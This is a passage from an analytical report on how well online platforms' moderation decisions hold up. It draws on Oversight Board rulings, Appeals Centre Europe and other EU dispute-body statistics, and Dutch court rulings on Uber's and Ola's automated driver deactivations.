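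If 500,000 of a year's appeals contested removed posts and Meta was wrong in one in a thousand of them, there would be 500 mistakes, enough to fill the Board's docket of 65 cases a year for more than seven years. If Meta was wrong in half of them, there would be 250,000. Either way, the Board could overturn all 65 decisions or hardly any, depending on which cases it picked. Overturning all 65 would show only that Meta was wrong in at least about 0.01 percent of the appeals.

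Overturned decisions also include violations that Meta missed, which count towards the same overturn rate as posts it wrongly removed. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, its online list of rulings, includes a case in which Meta should have taken down a deepfake video of a British local politician. In another, Meta left up a comment that Romani people "should not exist" and removed it after the Board raised the appeal.

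The Board's cases are more useful as examples of how enforcement fails. In a ruling on a poem about protests in Argentina, the Board raised concerns about repeated wrongful removals of Instagram carousels, which are posts with several images. In another case, it took up two removed posts that had reported on a Kenyan minister's remarks about protesters. A single ruling shows that a type of mistake exists, and usually something about its cause. Meta, which has the data, can then count how many other posts the mistake affected.

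Some of these failures come from the rule itself. Meta told the Board that the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", had led to more removals than any other word. Meta treated any use of the word about a person it had designated as dangerous as praise, but people also use it in news reports and in mourning. Software that removed these posts was applying the policy correctly, so auditors checking against the policy would have counted the removals as correct, and reviewers who followed it would have rejected the appeals.

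Meta relaxed the rule in 2024. The Board's data team then found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word rose 19.5 percent. Events in the Middle East could also have increased use of the word, so the figure is weak evidence of how much speech the old rule had suppressed.

### A breast-cancer post and a nudity classifier

In January 2021, in one of its first cases, the Board ruled on a post that Meta had already restored. An Instagram user in Brazil had posted an image in October 2020 to raise awareness of breast cancer. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them showing a nipple, and Portuguese text explaining the symptoms. Meta's automated enforcement software removed the post for nudity, although the company's rules allowed nipples in images meant to raise awareness of breast cancer.

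Meta, then called Facebook, restored the post after the Board selected the case. Meta argued that the Board should drop it because the two sides no longer disagreed. The Board refused, partly because the user had gone without the post in the meantime and partly because the same thing could happen to others.

The software correctly recognised a nipple but missed the reason for showing it, which was written in the image. Such software will make most of its mistakes on the posts that the exception was written to protect, and this barely affects the overall figures. Suppose people publish 6,000 breast-cancer posts and the software removes 5,000 of them, along with 995,000 images that do break the nudity rules. Only 0.5 percent of its removals would be errors, which most companies would be happy to report, but it would have removed 83 percent of the breast-cancer posts.

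The Board also recommended that the company improve its detection of text in images, tell users when software had made a decision, and let them appeal such decisions to a person. It asked the company to conduct an internal audit of a representative sample of automated removals and to publish, for each rule, how many automated removals human reviewers later reversed.

The last two requests would have covered mistakes whether or not people appealed them. Meta did change its systems to better protect breast-cancer posts. Almost five years later, it began publishing precision, but it did not break the figures down by rule or report automated removals separately.

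The Board's 2026 list includes a similar mistake. Meta removed an educational Instagram video about the anatomy of the vulva, then restored it with a warning screen after the Board raised the user's appeal. It is unclear from the summary whether software or a person removed the video. Health posts were evidently still at risk of wrongful removal five years after the breast-cancer ruling, but one video can't show whether that risk had fallen.

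### A cartoon in the image bank

In September 2020 a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that looked like the crest of the national police. It showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Facebook removed it 16 months later because it matched an image in one of Meta's Media Matching Service banks.

A bank is a store of images and videos that human reviewers have judged to break the rules. Software compares posts with everything in the bank and removes the matches, whoever posted them. Reviewers then don't have to judge the same picture thousands of times, but the software repeats their original judgment even when it was wrong. In this case, a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon, which was ordinary political criticism, to the bank.

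According to the Board's 2022 ruling, 215 people appealed the removal of the cartoon, and 98 percent of them succeeded. Reviewers therefore decided about 211 times that the cartoon was allowed. But each successful appeal restored only that person's post. Meta did not pass the results back to the bank, so the software kept removing the cartoon from other people's pages until the case reached the Board.

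Users can go to the Board only after Meta has turned them down, so the user whose case the Board heard was presumably one of the four or so who lost their appeals. If all 215 had won, the Board might never have learned of the bank's mistake.

Unlike most reversal rates, the 98 percent rate is strong evidence of what share of the removals were mistakes. Appealed removals may normally differ from the rest in many ways, but here all the removals involved the same picture. If the picture was allowed for the people who appealed, it was almost certainly allowed for those who did not. A few users may have added captions that broke a rule, which might explain some of the failed appeals.

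It is harder to work out how many posts Meta removed this way. For the four Facebook rules compared earlier, between 2.6 and 21.4 percent of removals in the EU led to an appeal. At those rates, 215 appeals would mean roughly 1,000 to 8,300 removals, all caused by one reviewer's mistake. The Board's five-year review warns that a wrong entry can affect thousands or millions of posts.

Meta could have spotted the problem much earlier. Facebook reverses its decision in about 35 percent of EU complaints over removed posts. If each appeal about an image had that chance of success, the chance of the first ten all succeeding would be about 1 in 36,000. A rule that sent an image back for review after ten successful appeals in a row would have caught the cartoon with about 200 appeals still to come.

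A random audit would probably have missed the mistaken removals of the cartoon. Facebook removed at least 365 million items in the third quarter of 2025. If 5,000 of those had been copies of the cartoon, a random sample of 10,000 removals would most likely have contained none. If the sample had included a copy, the auditors would have seen one mistaken removal among hundreds, with no sign that thousands of others came from the same source.

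The Board urged Meta to reassess any banked image with a high rate of successful appeals and to remove it from the bank quickly if it turned out to be allowed. Meta set up a team to manage the banks better and introduced a "spike" detection mechanism that looks for a high volume of wrongly matched posts. Because this mechanism depends on volume, it will miss an image that only a dozen people share, or one whose owners have given up on appeals.

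Another change that the Board recommended could also make mistakes harder to detect. Since early 2025, Meta has let people notified of a first violation of its less serious rules either appeal or avoid a strike by completing a short educational exercise. Nearly 3 million people started the exercise in three months, and more than 80 percent finished it. The exercise is a sensible way to treat people who broke a rule, but people whose posts were wrongly removed may also find it easier than appealing. If one in ten of the people who finished had done nothing wrong, about 240,000 mistakes would have gone unappealed.

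### The first ruling on an account ban

The Oversight Board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook in 2021 but did not rule on a permanent account ban until 2026. Its charter gives it no authority over users' appeals against account closures, so it had to turn away what it calls innumerable complaints from people who had lost accounts. Meta then referred a ban to it as a pilot, and the Board upheld the ban on 4 June 2026 in *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*.

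In 2025, Meta permanently closed an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face, and a third used a sexual insult against her. Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. Its staff removed the insult after her complaint first reached them, then identified the death threats and closed the account when the complaint came up again. The Board called the threats credible and found the ban necessary to protect her.

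This case counts as one decision for Meta and none against, but it provides almost no evidence about wrongful bans, because Meta chose the case and the account holder had threatened to have someone shot. The user did not submit a statement. The software also made the opposite of its usual error by leaving the threats up.

The ruling is more informative about the rules that apply to every account. Meta can close an account for a single violation it considers egregious, which the Board calls "one and done", or when the account's strikes pass a threshold. The Board found the two systems hard to tell apart, even after reading all the relevant pages. One page puts a 30-day restriction at five strikes and another at ten. Meta bases decisions about egregious violations on factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board considered so broad that two reviewers could reach different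 results on the same facts.

Rules this vague would also make an audit of bans less reliable, because the policy may support either label.

The Board also found that Instagram has almost nothing between a warning and a permanent ban. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Instead, it blocks them from broadcasting live, which only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can do. Meta had blocked the banned account from live broadcasts ten times, seven of them for 30 days, without much effect on what it posted. The Board suggested temporarily making such accounts read-only. Someone wrongly put in read-only mode for a month would lose much less than someone wrongly banned, even if the software made mistakes just as often.

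More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Most came from people who did not understand why they had lost an account or thought the reason was wrong. Many said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. Others reported that hackers had used their accounts, that they could not appeal, or that Meta had banned their new accounts for evading the original ban. Organisations also commented, including the digital rights group SMEX, which later welcomed the ruling.

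These comments are a self-selected sample, and the Board did not check the individual claims. It called the accounts of near-instant rejections anecdotal. But the complaints match the bans that journalists have documented, and they show which parts of the process deserve an audit. Bans for child exploitation would be the obvious place to start.

The Oversight Board wrote that appeals are not effective if they put a decision through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". Such a review would never reverse a ban. Some of Meta's appeals may work this way, particularly those rejected within moments, but not all of them can, since Instagram reversed its decision in 38.6 percent of the EU complaints about closed accounts in the first half of 2025.

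The Board therefore proposed that users be able to give written reasons for their appeals, which would at least change the information under review, and that people review the unclear cases. It also wanted companies to tell users what role automation played in a review or penalty, and to let banned users keep access to the reasons for their ban and the appeal form.

It also listed figures that platforms should publish, including how many accounts they close under each "one and done" rule, by region and language. These figures would fill a large gap, but the list omits appeals and reversals, so no reversal rate for bans could be calculated from it.

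### Meta's response

Meta has to respond publicly to the Board's recommendations within 60 days, but this ruling contained none because the Board treated the case as a pilot. The Board instead offered principles for the whole industry and said it expected to make formal recommendations in later account cases. The Board also upheld the ban, so Meta had nothing to reverse. Meta does not appear to have published a formal response to the ruling.

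Before the ruling, Turner (2026) wrote for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the Board's review would bring greater transparency to decisions about accounts. However, Meta has not fully met an older request from the Board, made in the Trump case, to publish the number of accounts it restricts, with reasons, by region and country. Meta now lists this request as partly implemented and its work on it as complete, because its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act contain such data for EU member states. Those reports do not cover users outside the EU.

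### The 2026 statement on elections

Instagram suspended the No Kings account during protests against President Trump. Three days later, on 20 October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement about "recurring enforcement failures" around elections. They also criticised Meta for wrongly applying its fraud policies to the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches.

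The statement is not a ruling, and the co-chairs did not have the answers from Meta that a case would have given them. They mainly argued that Meta already had a safeguard that should have worked, its cross-check program, which gives selected accounts a human review before Meta acts against them. The co-chairs wanted to know why No Kings was not in the program. They thought Meta's expert reviewers should have seen the Lula case as well.

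Adding such accounts to cross-check would probably prevent some damaging mistakes, including the ones outsiders are most likely to notice, but ordinary users would still get the same automated decisions. Fewer scandals would therefore not mean that the software had improved. The Board had earlier found that Meta ran cross-check in a way that disadvantaged regular users.

The co-chairs again asked Meta to publish measures of how well its election work performs, as they had after Brazil's 2022 election. Meta tends to cite totals, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but that number rises whether the accounts were fake or belonged to real campaigners.

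### The second accounts case

The Oversight Board announced another account case on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026). Meta had permanently closed an Instagram account in February. The profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist movement of the early twentieth century, and the account name contained a racial slur. According to Meta, the account had never posted anything else.

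The case raises a question about context, because a history page might use the same photograph. Meta told the Board that it would also have removed the image from an ordinary post, but that using it as a profile picture signalled support for the movement. The Board has asked for comments on how much discretion reviewers should have when a name or a picture is the only evidence.

The case is less likely to reveal much about automated bans, because two users had reported the account and a human reviewer made the decision. The announcement is labeled "User Appeal", but Meta referred the case and told the Board that the account's owner had not appealed. Both of the Board's cases on permanent bans have therefore come from Meta, and in both a person decided that the account had broken the rules. The Board has not yet examined a case in which software closed an account and the owner says this was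 a mistake, which is what most of the 750 commenters described.

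## Appeals Centre Europe and decisions made without evidence

The Oversight Board rules on a few dozen cases a year, all about Meta. Since 2024, people in the EU have also been able to take disputes with many online platforms to independent bodies under Article 21 of the DSA. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, made more than 10,000 decisions in the year to March 2026. In over 7,000 of them, its reviewers never saw the disputed post or account because the platform didn't send it.

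### How out-of-court dispute settlement works

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, national regulators certify the dispute bodies for up to five years if the bodies are impartial and have the necessary expertise. Germany certified its first, User Rights in Berlin, in August 2024. By June 2026 there were nine certified bodies in eight countries (Eder, Russo and colleagues, 2026, *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*).

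Users can challenge removed posts, suspended accounts and other restrictions. People and organisations that reported a post can also file a dispute if the platform left it up. RTR's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), the annual report of Austria's certified body, describes the procedure as a step for users who have already been through the platform's internal complaint system.

The Centre charges platforms a fee for each dispute it decides and charges users nothing. RTR would charge users only if they clearly abused the procedure. Because users choose the body and platforms pay for each case, a body could gain business by being generous to users. The Centre is a not-for-profit and says its fee only covers costs. Its start-up grant came from the trust that funds the Oversight Board.

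The rulings do not bind the platform, since Article 21 set up a cheap alternative to the courts, and anyone still unhappy can go to court. Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Tech Policy Press (2025) that a ruling can be seen as advisory. The law still requires platforms to "engage, in good faith" with the body (quoted in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes, 2026). Thomas Hughes runs the Centre and was the founding director of the Oversight Board.

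When the Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the disputed post or, for a suspended account, the last piece of content that allegedly broke the rules. If the platform sends the content, reviewers decide whether it followed its own policies, taking human rights into account. If it sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favor. If the disputed post is still online, reviewers can open the user's link instead.

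An overturned decision does not always mean the platform misread a rule. The Centre's first *Transparency Report*, covering November 2024 to August 2025, describes a Facebook post claiming that people who do not identify as strictly male or female should see a psychiatrist. Meta had found no violation, but the Centre overturned that decision based on the stated purpose of Meta's hateful conduct policy and the company's general principles. An auditor applying only the detailed rules might have agreed with Meta.

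### One set of decisions, several overturn rates

The Centre's second *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. In that period, the Centre upheld 1,193 platform decisions and overturned 1,714 after review. It also made 7,378 default decisions. The overturn rate depends on which of these cases are counted.

| Cases counted | Overturned | Total | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions, counting defaults as overturned | 9,092 | 10,285 | 88% |
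| All decisions, counting only those overturned after review | 1,714 | 10,285 | 17% |
| Reviewed decisions | 1,714 | 2,907 | 59% |
| Reviewed: content left up | 1,350 | 2,160 | 63% |
| Reviewed: content removed | 306 | 591 | 52% |
| Reviewed: accounts suspended | 45 | 132 | 34% |
| Reviewed: removals and suspensions together | 351 | 723 | 49% |

The last four rows are sums of the Centre's counts for each platform, which leave out a few cases. The Centre's own figure for suspended accounts is 35 percent.

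Users won 88 percent of the disputes, but nobody examined the evidence in most of those wins. If the reviewers were right in the cases they examined, the share of the disputed platform decisions that were wrong could be anywhere from 17 to 88 percent.

The 59 percent is a better guide to the platforms' judgment, but about three-quarters of the cases behind it challenge a platform's decision to leave content up. For removals and suspensions, the rate on review was 49 percent. People chose to bring these disputes, so even that rate does not show what share of all sanctions were wrong. The Centre also does not say whether software or people made each decision.

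### Suspended accounts

The Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category. More than 5,000 were eligible by the end of March 2026. The Centre's reviewers saw the content in fewer than 150 of them and overturned 35 percent of those suspensions. The overturn rate was 45 percent for Facebook (25 of 56), 30 percent for Instagram (6 of 20) and 25 percent for TikTok (14 of 56).

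If there were exactly 5,000 eligible disputes, the 45 suspensions that reviewers found wrong and the 87 they found right would leave 4,868 unknown. The share of disputed suspensions that were wrong could then be anywhere from 0.9 percent, if all the unknown ones were right, to 98.3 percent, if they were all wrong.

Of the 132 suspensions reviewed, 34 percent were wrong, with a margin of error of about 8 points if the cases were a random sample. But the reviewers saw only cases for which a platform sent content, and the platforms' reasons for sending it could be related to whether the suspension was right. As an estimate for all the cases, 34 percent would be too low if platforms found it easier to produce evidence for well-founded bans, and too high if the missing cases were mostly spam accounts with no single offending post.

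In its first report, the Centre said it had overturned platforms in more than 90 percent of its decisions on suspended accounts. Many of these were default decisions, made without evidence. The figure is a poor measure of how many disputed bans were mistakes, since reviewers later upheld about two-thirds of the bans they could examine.

Some of the worst bans described earlier would not appear in either figure because the Centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts, impersonation or child sexual abuse material. Eder and colleagues report that Hungary's dispute body also rejected cases in which a platform suspended an account after a hack, because it could not identify a separate decision to challenge.

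### Why the platforms send no content

The Centre says the platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content behind most suspensions. Some say they cannot find it, although the user has supplied everything the platforms agreed was needed to identify it. Others send something of little use, such as the user's profile text. Some argue that Article 21 does not cover the repeated sharing of possibly violating content, but the Centre disagrees.

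Meta received more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts, and the Centre says it sent the content in fewer than 100.

When the first report came out, the Centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. A YouTube spokesperson blamed the Centre, saying it had not put in place the privacy safeguards needed for sharing user data, according to a news agency report carried by Black Belt News Network (2025). The two have since signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube has sent its first posts but maintains that the DSA does not cover comments.

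TikTok often said it could not locate posts, according to Courthouse News. This may well be true, since Eder and colleagues say that some platforms struggle to trace a moderation decision from start to finish because the records are in separate systems. But if a company cannot find the content behind a ban, it is hard to see how its staff could have properly checked the ban when the user complained.

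The Centre may also be asking for posts that do not exist. Platforms had imposed most of these suspensions under their account policies rather than their rules about what people post, and such a ban may rest on login records or links to other accounts. The platform would then need to share those records, and YouTube's objection about privacy would matter more.

RTR's experience suggests that the stated reason for a ban can also be wrong. Platforms sometimes told it that a suspension was correct but should have been made under a different rule, for example hate speech instead of spam. A user who had appealed by disputing the spam accusation would not have addressed the rule the platform later cited.

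Ruling for the user by default is sensible, because otherwise a platform could defeat any dispute by ignoring it. But default decisions put little pressure on platforms, which can refuse to restore the account and fairly say that nobody found their decision wrong. Users write to the Centre every week to complain that they won and nothing changed.

### Errors in both directions

Disputes about content left up provide information about violations that the platforms missed, which appeals by sanctioned users cannot provide. Evidence is also easier to get in these disputes because the post is usually still online. About a third of the Centre's decisions on them were defaults, compared with about two-thirds for removed posts and, by subtraction, about 97 percent for suspended accounts.

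Under the same rule, platforms often removed posts they should have kept and kept posts they should have removed.

| Rule | Removed posts the Centre would restore | Posts left up that the Centre would remove |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 35 of 77 (45%) | 1,006 of 1,433 (70%) |
| Violence and crime | 12 of 20 (60%) | 138 of 183 (75%) |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 111 of 229 (48%) | 11 of 18 (61%) |
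| Restricted goods and services | 65 of 100 (65%) | 0 of 19 |
| Misinformation | 0 of 12 | 96 of 310 (31%) |

For hate speech, moving the removal threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other, so a platform would have to get better at telling abuse from legitimate posts to reduce both. For restricted goods, the reviewed errors were all wrongful removals, which might mean that platforms are too strict, but 19 cases are too few to be confident.

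The rates for content left up depend heavily on who files. Nearly half of the reviewed cases came from three organisations that collect hate speech: digiQ in Slovakia, the "NEVER AGAIN" Association in Poland and Media Diversity Institute Global in Belgium. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84 percent of digiQ's cases and 64 percent of those from "NEVER AGAIN". Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist posts on Instagram around a Champions League match and won all 20 that the Centre had reviewed. Experienced organisations probably choose clear violations, so 63 percent is probably well above the share of all rejected reports that platforms got wrong.

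They may also be finding real gaps. Most of digiQ's disputes concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed at all.

HateAid, a German organisation that supports people affected by online abuse, reported content that it considered illegal, then challenged the platforms' decisions through internal complaints and dispute settlement. According to the German summary, *Recht ohne Reichweite* (HateAid, 2025), platforms removed only about half of the content even after every step. The test followed content from the initial report, whereas the Centre's figures cover only the minority of cases that reached a dispute body. But HateAid chose the items and judged their legality itself.

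### Why 52 percent became 85.5 percent

The European Commission reported that dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of closed cases. For the second half, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 7,770 decided disputes in the largest platforms' reports, with 85.5 percent going against the platform.

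Appeals Centre Europe started issuing default decisions in August 2025, and its monthly total rose from 110 decisions in July to 818 in August. The total could rise this way without the platforms getting any worse. From January to August, the Centre made 1,565 decisions, of which 52 percent, or about 814, were defaults, almost the same number as all its decisions in August. In the cases it reviewed over those eight months, it overturned the platform about 52 percent of the time.

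If the bodies kept overturning 52 percent of the decisions they reviewed, and 70 percent of all their decisions became defaults, the overall overturn rate would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.52, or about 86 percent. The Centre's share of defaults for the year to March 2026 was 72 percent. Defaults alone can therefore account for nearly all of the rise, though other bodies with different practices also contributed to the total.

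The two figures also cover different platforms and may count cases differently. Meta's reports for the first half of 2025 list 491 rulings received for Facebook, 295 of them against Meta, and 241 for Instagram, 195 of them against. Together, 67 percent of the rulings went against Meta, compared with the Commission's figure of 52 percent for the same six months. The Commission's figure includes TikTok, whose decisions may have been upheld more often, and its "closed cases" may include disputes that ended without a ruling. Meta counts only the rulings it receives, because it cannot track how many disputes people submit.

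### User Rights and the other bodies

User Rights has a similar gap between its two rates. In 2025 it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1 percent of those with a substantive review. Where it needed a platform to supply restricted content, it made 66 percent of its decisions without the necessary information, and it decided nearly all of those cases for the user. These figures come from Eder and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights.

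User Rights' rate of 72.1 percent is well above the Centre's 59 percent, but the two bodies handle different mixes of cases. User Rights also lets platforms reverse their decisions before it rules, and they did so in 35.8 percent of completed cases. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2 percent at another. Platforms may have made some of these early reversals out of goodwill rather than because they accepted that they had made an error.

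In Austria, 65.7 percent of RTR's cases in 2025 concerned accounts. A complicated sign-up process on the platforms' side hindered cooperation in about 44 percent of RTR's admissible cases.

### Whether platforms follow the rulings

The evidence on compliance is patchy, and each source defines it differently. User Rights measures how often the platform ended up handling the content as the body recommended, including cases where the body agreed with the platform. This rate was close to 90 percent at TikTok and about 13 percent at Meta. The share of users who got what they asked for was 69 percent at TikTok, 53 percent at LinkedIn and below 7 percent at Meta.

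Meta reported that it implemented 32 percent of rulings on Facebook and 23 percent on Instagram in the first half of 2025. It did not say whether these are shares of all rulings or only of those against it. If Meta had counted every ruling in its favor as implemented, Facebook's share would have been at least 40 percent, so the 32 percent must leave out some of those favorable rulings. Meta acted on at most about 157 Facebook rulings in those six months. It took a median of 42.5 hours to finish dealing with a ruling, so it appears to look at them.

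The Centre cannot calculate a compliance rate because platforms do not consistently tell it what they did in response to its decisions. It knows of some successes. For example, Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude in March 2026. But of the more than 1,000 decisions the Centre sent platforms on disputes from the three hate speech organisations, it knew of only a handful that they had carried out.

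A platform's refusal to comply does not show that the ruling was mistaken. Meta's low compliance rates may partly reflect default decisions, which give a platform no new reason to reverse its original decision. Separate compliance figures for reviewed cases and defaults would help to test this.

In January 2026, the Commission received a European Parliament question about whether it would set minimum standards for dispute settlement, including how platforms implement rulings. Platforms, dispute bodies, regulators and the Commission have since been working on recommended practices. The Centre hopes these will settle what a platform must hand over when someone disputes a ban.

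## Uber and Ola drivers in the Dutch courts

Appeals Centre Europe can ask a platform for the evidence behind a ban but can't make it answer. A court can order a company to hand over the evidence and charge it a penalty for each day it refuses. Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, went to court in Amsterdam, where the judges looked closely at how people at Uber had reviewed accusations generated by software.

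### The accusations

In October 2020, three British drivers and one Portuguese driver sued Uber, according to The Next Web's *Uber is being sued by drivers claiming to have been sacked* (2020). Uber had closed their accounts for fraud and told all four that the decision was final. Uber's messages to three of them did not specify what they had done, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. The drivers said an algorithm had dismissed them, and Uber replied that people had been involved.

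Uber's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of what Uber's systems treated as suspicious: unnecessary detours that raised the fare, and trips that drivers accepted without intending to complete. A closed road can also force a detour, and a driver may abandon a trip because the passenger is abusive, so it matters whether anyone asks the driver for an explanation.

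Uber treated the four deactivations as final, so they would have counted as sanctions in any statistics but could not have produced a reversal. The drivers' only remaining option was to sue.

Two related cases concerned access to data. According to TaxiPoint, six drivers sued Uber and three sued Ola after the companies refused their requests.

### Article 22 and the right of access

The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person get human intervention, give their side and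 contest the decision.

The drivers had lost their work and their contracts with Uber, so the effects were clearly significant. The dispute was about whether the decisions were based "solely" on automated processing. If any human involvement were enough, a company could escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "confirm". European regulators' guidelines therefore require the involvement to be meaningful. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that it cannot be merely symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

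Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. They can also ask whether a company makes automated decisions about them and, if so, for meaningful information about the logic, significance and likely consequences. A driver can use Article 15 to find out what an accusation is based on and Article 22 to challenge how the company reached it.

Neither article requires a court to decide whether the accusation is true. A deactivation can be right or wrong whether it was wholly automated or approved by two careful people.

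### The first rulings

The Amsterdam District Court rejected the four drivers' Article 22 claim in March 2021. Uber told the court that a specialized team investigated every fraud signal, following internal protocols, and that two employees had to agree before closing an account. The court concluded from this that there had been meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. But it ordered Uber to disclose data about the alleged fraud, according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers.

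Ola did worse the same month, when the court found that it had made a fully automated decision and ordered it to explain the logic behind that decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognized a right to such an explanation.

Six drivers, five British and one Dutch, won much more in a separate case. The court declared that Uber had dismissed them by automated means and ordered it to restore their accounts within a week, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The blog dates the order to 14 April 2021, but a law professor's slides on Zwenneblog (2022) date the judgment to 24 February.

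Uber did not appear in court to defend itself, and Dutch courts normally grant an unopposed claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* quotes Uber's complaint that the ruling was "automatic and not considered". That complaint was fair. The drivers had said roughly the same about their dismissals, but the ruling, like the default decisions in the previous section, is not evidence of what Uber's staff had actually done.

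### How the appeal court tested the review

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three cases from March 2021. It found that Uber had breached Article 22 by closing the accounts of three of the four drivers. It said Uber had not shown that the human review was "much more than a purely symbolic act".

Uber's reviewers worked on a risk team in Kraków. Uber said they had manually investigated each case, but it did not make their qualifications clear to the court, so it is difficult to judge whether they met the guidelines' requirement of competence.

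Under the protocols, reviewers were to consider other facts and circumstances as well as the software's output. This safeguard is important because a reviewer who sees only the software's output has little basis for disagreeing with it. But Uber did not explain which additional facts its staff had considered in these three cases or how those facts had affected the outcome, so the court had no account of anyone following the protocols.

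On paper, either of the two reviewers could prevent a deactivation, because both had to agree to it. If each independently caught half of the software's mistakes, together they would catch 75 percent. But the second reviewer would catch no additional mistakes if both simply trusted the software.

The court looked for signs that the review could affect the outcome. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or numbers of drivers whom the team had contacted after a warning and a temporary block before deciding, based on that conversation, whether to close their accounts.

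Finally, the court considered whether Uber had heard the drivers' side. It saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three who won or given them a chance to respond. Neither side disputed that the fourth driver had attended a personal interview before Uber closed his account. The court found that this made real human intervention plausible enough, and he lost.

Whether the reviewer interviewed the driver is a fairly crude test of a review. A reviewer who studies a driver's GPS records for an hour without calling him may do a better job than one who makes up his mind and then holds a five-minute interview. But a reviewer who has spoken to the driver has at least had the chance to learn about the road closure, which the software's records may not show.

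### Who had to prove it

The two courts disagreed mainly about how much Uber had to prove. The District Court accepted Uber's description of its procedure, while the Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what had happened to these drivers. In slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a law professor asked whether the appeal court had partly reversed the burden of proof, since a party in a Dutch civil case normally has to prove the facts it relies on.

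The appeal court's approach seems the better one, because only Uber could know who had opened each file and what that person had written. Uber could reasonably object that the drivers had not proved that nobody looked at their cases, but the drivers had no way to prove it. A company that reviews cases properly should be able to show this from its own records.

But it also limits what the ruling establishes. The court found only that Uber had not substantiated a real review. It did not find that Uber's staff had approved the deactivations without thinking. On the same facts, the courts found no breaches of Article 22 in the four deactivations in 2021 and three in 2023, because the judges' demands on Uber had changed.

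### The order to explain

The Court of Appeal also decided what a company must tell someone after an automated decision. Metikoš reports that the company has to disclose the factors it took into account and their relative weight "at an aggregate level". The information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons. The court largely granted the drivers' requests across the three cases. The cases also covered how Uber matched passengers with drivers and set fares, and how Ola calculated a fraud probability score.

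Both companies argued that an explanation would expose trade secrets. Uber added that fraudsters could use it to avoid detection. This is a real risk, since a driver who knows exactly which length of detour raises an alarm can stay just below it. But the court held that this risk could not justify withholding everything, because the companies could give a partial explanation.

The court held that Article 15 requires an explanation of the logic only for decisions made solely by automated means. Austria's data protection authority had granted a similar request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading, because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Under the Dutch reading, the interviewed driver had no right to an explanation of the logic, although an interview does not make a fraud score easier to understand.

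The EU's Court of Justice has since made this gap somewhat smaller. In December 2023, it held in a case about a German credit agency that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. It is less clear how this applies to a company that uses its own software. In February 2025, the court held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides what the person may see.

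### Penalties for withholding the explanation

Uber did not comply with the appeal court's order for two of the drivers. On 5 October 2023, the District Court ruled that Uber owed them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by the ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records the same amounts. At that daily rate, the total represents 146 days.

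Uber had sent more information about its human review, which the appeal court had already found inadequate, but nothing useful about the software's part in the decision. It again argued that the deactivations had not been automated. The judge wrote that Uber might be "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model.

Three years after the first filing, two drivers still had no proper explanation of why the software had flagged them for fraud. The litigation had produced much better evidence about Uber's reviewers than about its fraud detection.

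### What the rulings add to a reversal rate

The appeal court assessed the quality of the review by asking what the reviewers knew, whom they spoke to and what difference they made. A reversal rate alone cannot show that quality.

Suppose software flags 1,000 drivers for fraud and 100 of them are innocent. If the review is symbolic, the company deactivates all 1,000 and its error share is 10 percent. If reviewers clear 60 of the innocent drivers and mistakenly clear 18 of the guilty ones, the company deactivates 922 drivers, of whom 40 are innocent, and its error share is about 4 percent. If the staff who conduct the symbolic review also reject every appeal, the reversal rate under that review is zero despite the higher error share.

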